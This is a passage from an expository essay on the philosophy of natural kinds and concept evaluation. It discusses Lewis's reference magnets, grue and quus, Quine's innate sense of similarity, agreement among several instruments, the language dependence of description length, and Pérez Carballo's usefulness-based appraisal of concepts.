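Lewis answered that the meaning of a word depends on both use and *eligibility*. An interpretation fits use well if it makes true the sentences people are firmly disposed to assert, and it is highly eligible if it gives words natural meanings. When addition and quus fit use equally well, addition is the better interpretation because it is more natural. Some philosophers call natural properties "reference magnets" for this reason.

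Lewis proposed this in reply to Putnam, who argued in 1980 that a theory that fits every possible observation must be true, because its words can always be interpreted in a way that makes it true. On Lewis's view, that interpretation may be incorrect because the meanings it assigns are too unnatural, so a theory could fit every possible observation and still be false.

If he is right, whether 70 is the correct answer depends partly on addition being more natural than quus. One of several objections comes from the philosopher Barry Taylor, whom Pérez Carballo quotes in *Conceptual Evaluation*. Taylor accepts that the physical world might have natural divisions but finds it "peculiarly unappealing" to suppose that mathematical reality does too. He thinks it more plausible that adding seems natural because of how people think about it. In that case, naturalness can't explain what the child means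 without relying on how people think.

Another objection is that the simple version of Lewis's theory can make words refer to the wrong things. Suppose a distant planet matched what people say about the Earth slightly better than the Earth does. Interpreting everyone's place names as names for places on that planet would make more of their sentences true without making the meanings any less natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis's full theory avoids this, because it starts from what people believe and want, and people have no detailed beliefs about distant planets.

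The full theory has its own difficulty. It assigns a person the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what they do, and it avoids beliefs about very unnatural properties where possible. Dorr and Hawthorne point out that anyone who is sure of one thing should also be sure of whatever follows from it. Someone sure that it is raining, for example, should be just as sure that it is raining or some emeralds are grue. A sensible person therefore has countless unnatural beliefs. Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that Lewis could instead require the whole pattern of a person's beliefs and desires to be as natural as possible.

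These objections don't refute the more modest claim that natural properties are usually easier to refer to. If there are intelligent beings elsewhere, they are far more likely to have a word for triangles than for figures with three to five sides whose longest side is at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

This doesn't make a match score a measure of naturalness. People can talk about grue and quus once they have defined them, so naturalness at most favours one meaning when nothing else decides. Once the meaning is settled, we can score an answer or an animal without knowing how natural the concept is. Measuring naturalness depends on whatever gives words their meanings, just as measuring fit does, because we can't ask how natural "dog" is until something has determined what "dog" means.

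### An inborn sense of similarity

The case that naturalness depends on detectors begins with how people learn. Suppose a child hears the word "yellow" applied to a lemon and a banana. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued that she could not apply it to new things unless she already found some things more alike than others. If everything seemed equally similar, as in Watanabe's theorem, her two examples would give her no more reason to apply the word to a daffodil than to a brick.

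Quine concluded that a standard of similarity is "in some sense innate" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*). In a longer passage quoted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), a post on the philosophy blog Evolving Thoughts, he explains why this sense works. Where it fits the regularities of nature well enough for people to make successful predictions, he suggests, it is presumably a product of natural selection. People's sense of similarity then changes as they grow up, and scientists eventually replace it with standards based on their theories.

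*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a short commentary written with artificial intelligence in mind, suggests that children start with more than a sense of similarity. It notes that they learn "apple" more easily than "yellow", even when their parents try to teach them colours early. Perhaps they are born with a tendency to divide the world into objects, and even with some ready-made kinds.

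Either way, people begin with detectors they didn't choose. Their later measurements improve on these, but nobody can start from a description of the world that involves no detector. Natural selection doesn't guarantee that the first detectors were right, as the grue leaves example showed.

However, as Scholz and Vosgerau argued, a detector can reveal how natural a category is without making it natural. In the nineteenth century, the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that people were using the word "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every piece of nephrite had been jadeite instead, and nobody before Damour's time could have noticed the difference, people would have judged the same stones to be good examples of jade, with the same confidence. Yet their category would have been more natural, because it would have contained only one mineral.

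Quine seems to have accepted this distinction. The 1987 notes quote him as holding that people's judgments of similarity depend on their theories, but that similarity itself "purports to be an objective relation in the world". The notes call this claim of objectivity questionable, and the jade example supports it only if we already accept that minerals differ independently of anyone's tests.

### What survives a change of instrument

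If one detector might mislead us, we can use several and keep the results on which they agree. For example, the gap between planets and smaller bodies appeared with different measures of how much a body dominates its orbit.

Hardness does less well. Pérez Carballo, drawing on the philosopher Mark Wilson, describes several tests for it. An engineer may press a steel ball into a metal and measure the dent, or see how well the metal resists abrasion. The two tests can rank the same two steels in opposite orders. Similarly, glass scratches steel but breaks more easily than steel when something presses into it, and nylon resists wear but not denting. Some materials scientists conclude that there is probably no single property of hardness.

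Agreement is good evidence only if the instruments don't share a flaw. Suppose each of three instruments wrongly reports a gap 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together 0.1% of the time. But if half of each instrument's errors come from a flaw that misleads all three, they are wrong together about 5% of the time. Adding more instruments with the same flaw can't reduce that rate below 5%. Vera's agents, which agreed about new images because they shared a vision network, had this weakness.

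We can't avoid choosing by using every possible instrument, either. For ten bodies there are 1,024 possible yes-or-no tests, one for each set of bodies that could pass, and any two bodies get the same result on exactly half of them. The Earth would then agree with Mars no more often than with the asteroid Ceres. As with the ugly duckling theorem, some tests have to count for more than others.

Biologists met a practical version of this problem in the 1960s and 1970s. Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010) describes how *numerical taxonomists* hoped to classify organisms without any theory, by giving computers many measurements. When researchers changed how they combined the measurements, they got different groups. They also had to decide how similar two organisms must be to belong in the same group. Bacteriologists tended to choose 70%, while other biologists chose 90%, 95% or even 99%.

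Varying the instruments therefore makes a result independent of any one detector, but someone still has to choose which detectors to use. There can be good reasons for the choice. A physicist can explain why a balance responds to mass, whereas no similar explanation exists for a test that passes the Earth and Ceres but fails Mars. These reasons come from theories already tested with other instruments, so the choice always relies on earlier theories and measurements.

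### Changing the language

A measure based on the length of descriptions seems to depend on the language, since "grue" is a short word for people who grew up with it. In the 1960s, mathematicians proved that there is a limit to this dependence. Take two programming languages, each of which can express any computation. Someone can write a program in language 1 that translates from language 2. If the program takes 200 bits, putting it in front of any description in language 2 produces a description that works in language 1. So if L₁(x) and L₂(x) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of some data x in each language,

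L₁(x) ≤ L₂(x) + 200

If the translator in the other direction also takes 200 bits, the two lengths never differ by more than 200 bits, however much data x contains.

This can still be enough to reverse a comparison. The amount a category saves is the length of the description without it minus the length with it. Each length can change by up to 200 bits, so the saving can change by up to 400. In the earlier example of 100 animals with two kinds of record, grouping like with like shortened the description from 300 bits to 106, a saving of 194. A change of language could eliminate that saving. With 1,000 animals, the description shrinks from 3,000 bits to 1,006, and at least 1,594 of the 1,994 bits saved would remain after the change.

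More data doesn't help us choose between green and grue, because until 2100 their descriptions differ in length only by the clause about the date. That clause takes the same number of bits for ten emeralds as for ten million, and a change of language can always outweigh it.

The 200 bits are also only an example. Somebody could design a language that gives any category, however contrived, a one-bit name, though translating from that language might take a very long program. To rule such languages out, we need some other reason to prefer ordinary ones.

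Dorr and Hawthorne mention that a follower of Lewis could measure the simplicity of a definition by the size of the smallest Turing machine, a kind of idealised computer, that writes it out. A long but repetitive definition would then count as simple. But the definition would still have to be written in Lewis's vocabulary of perfectly natural properties, which nobody has.

When a category saves more and more bits as data accumulate, taking the limit removes most of the dependence on language. The result still depends on what people chose to record. For example, the list that gave each animal's address in five ways would be just as misleading in any language.

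### Judging concepts by what they achieve

One could also give up on naturalness and ask how much a concept helps people predict and explain things. Pérez Carballo argues that naturalness can't be what makes a concept good for these purposes, even if some properties really are more natural than others. For instance, "methane" has a simpler definition than "saturated hydrocarbon", so it is more natural by Lewis's measure. But "saturated hydrocarbon", which covers methane and many related compounds, is often more useful to chemists.

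The mathematical concept of determinacy is another example. A two-player game without draws is *determined* if one player has a strategy that wins whatever the other does. Every such game that must end after a limited number of moves is determined, but some infinite games are not. The concept has helped mathematicians connect two branches of set theory that had seemed unrelated. Boyd's theory, which explains a concept's success by the causes that hold a cluster of properties together, does not apply here because nothing causes mathematical properties to occur together.

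On this view, hardness can be a good concept even though tests for it give conflicting results. "Surface" can be a good concept too. Engineers usually model the surface of a metal as a smooth, continuous sheet, but this model can't predict where cracks will start. Predicting that takes a model of individual atoms, and a whole piece of metal has too many atoms to model this way. Engineers therefore use the atomic model near the crack and the smooth one elsewhere. Pérez Carballo thinks the concept of a surface is valuable partly because it connects the two models, which we would miss if we scored each model's naturalness separately.

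What people need to explain also depends on what they know. If three sisters win the three prizes in a raffle, the result seems to need an explanation, but nobody is very surprised if three strangers win them. A perfectly natural property might never help to explain anything that people need to explain, and a concept for it might then be of little use.

Pérez Carballo doesn't regard his arguments as decisive and says he has no alternative theory of what makes concepts good. But his proposal changes the problem, because someone who judges concepts by their usefulness doesn't need a list of the world's natural properties. She does need to specify who is using the concept and for what. As Davis argued, the world then determines how useful the concept is.

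Sider would resist this change, since he holds that using concepts that follow the world's structure is an aim of belief in its own right, alongside truth. Dorr and Hawthorne object that a false belief about something natural should then be better than a false belief about something unnatural, but they think it is worse. A pill that gave someone many false beliefs about phone numbers would do less harm than a pill that made her wrong about whether neutrinos have mass.

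The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta asks why naturalness should matter to anyone seeking knowledge. He imagines a rival quality, "graturalness", which grue has more of than green. If someone says that natural properties are better because they make things similar, he replies that gratural ones make things "grimilar". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this kind of reply could undermine almost any claim that something is valuable for its own sake, including the claim that accurate prediction is. But someone who already wants accurate predictions has a reason to care whether the next emerald is green, and doesn't need to show that naturalness is valuable in itself.

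Usefulness doesn't depend on match scores either. An engineer can measure how well a steel fits "hard" without asking whether hardness is a useful concept, and a useful concept remains useful when a particular steel fits it badly. But researchers shouldn't measure usefulness simply by asking people to rate it. Thorne, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues (2021), in *Concept Appraisal*, asked people to rate concepts in eight ways, including how much they know about the category and whether a new fact about some members is likely to apply to others. The ratings were reliable, but four of the eight mainly reflected how well people felt they understood the concept, and someone can feel that they understand "jade" without knowing that it is two minerals.
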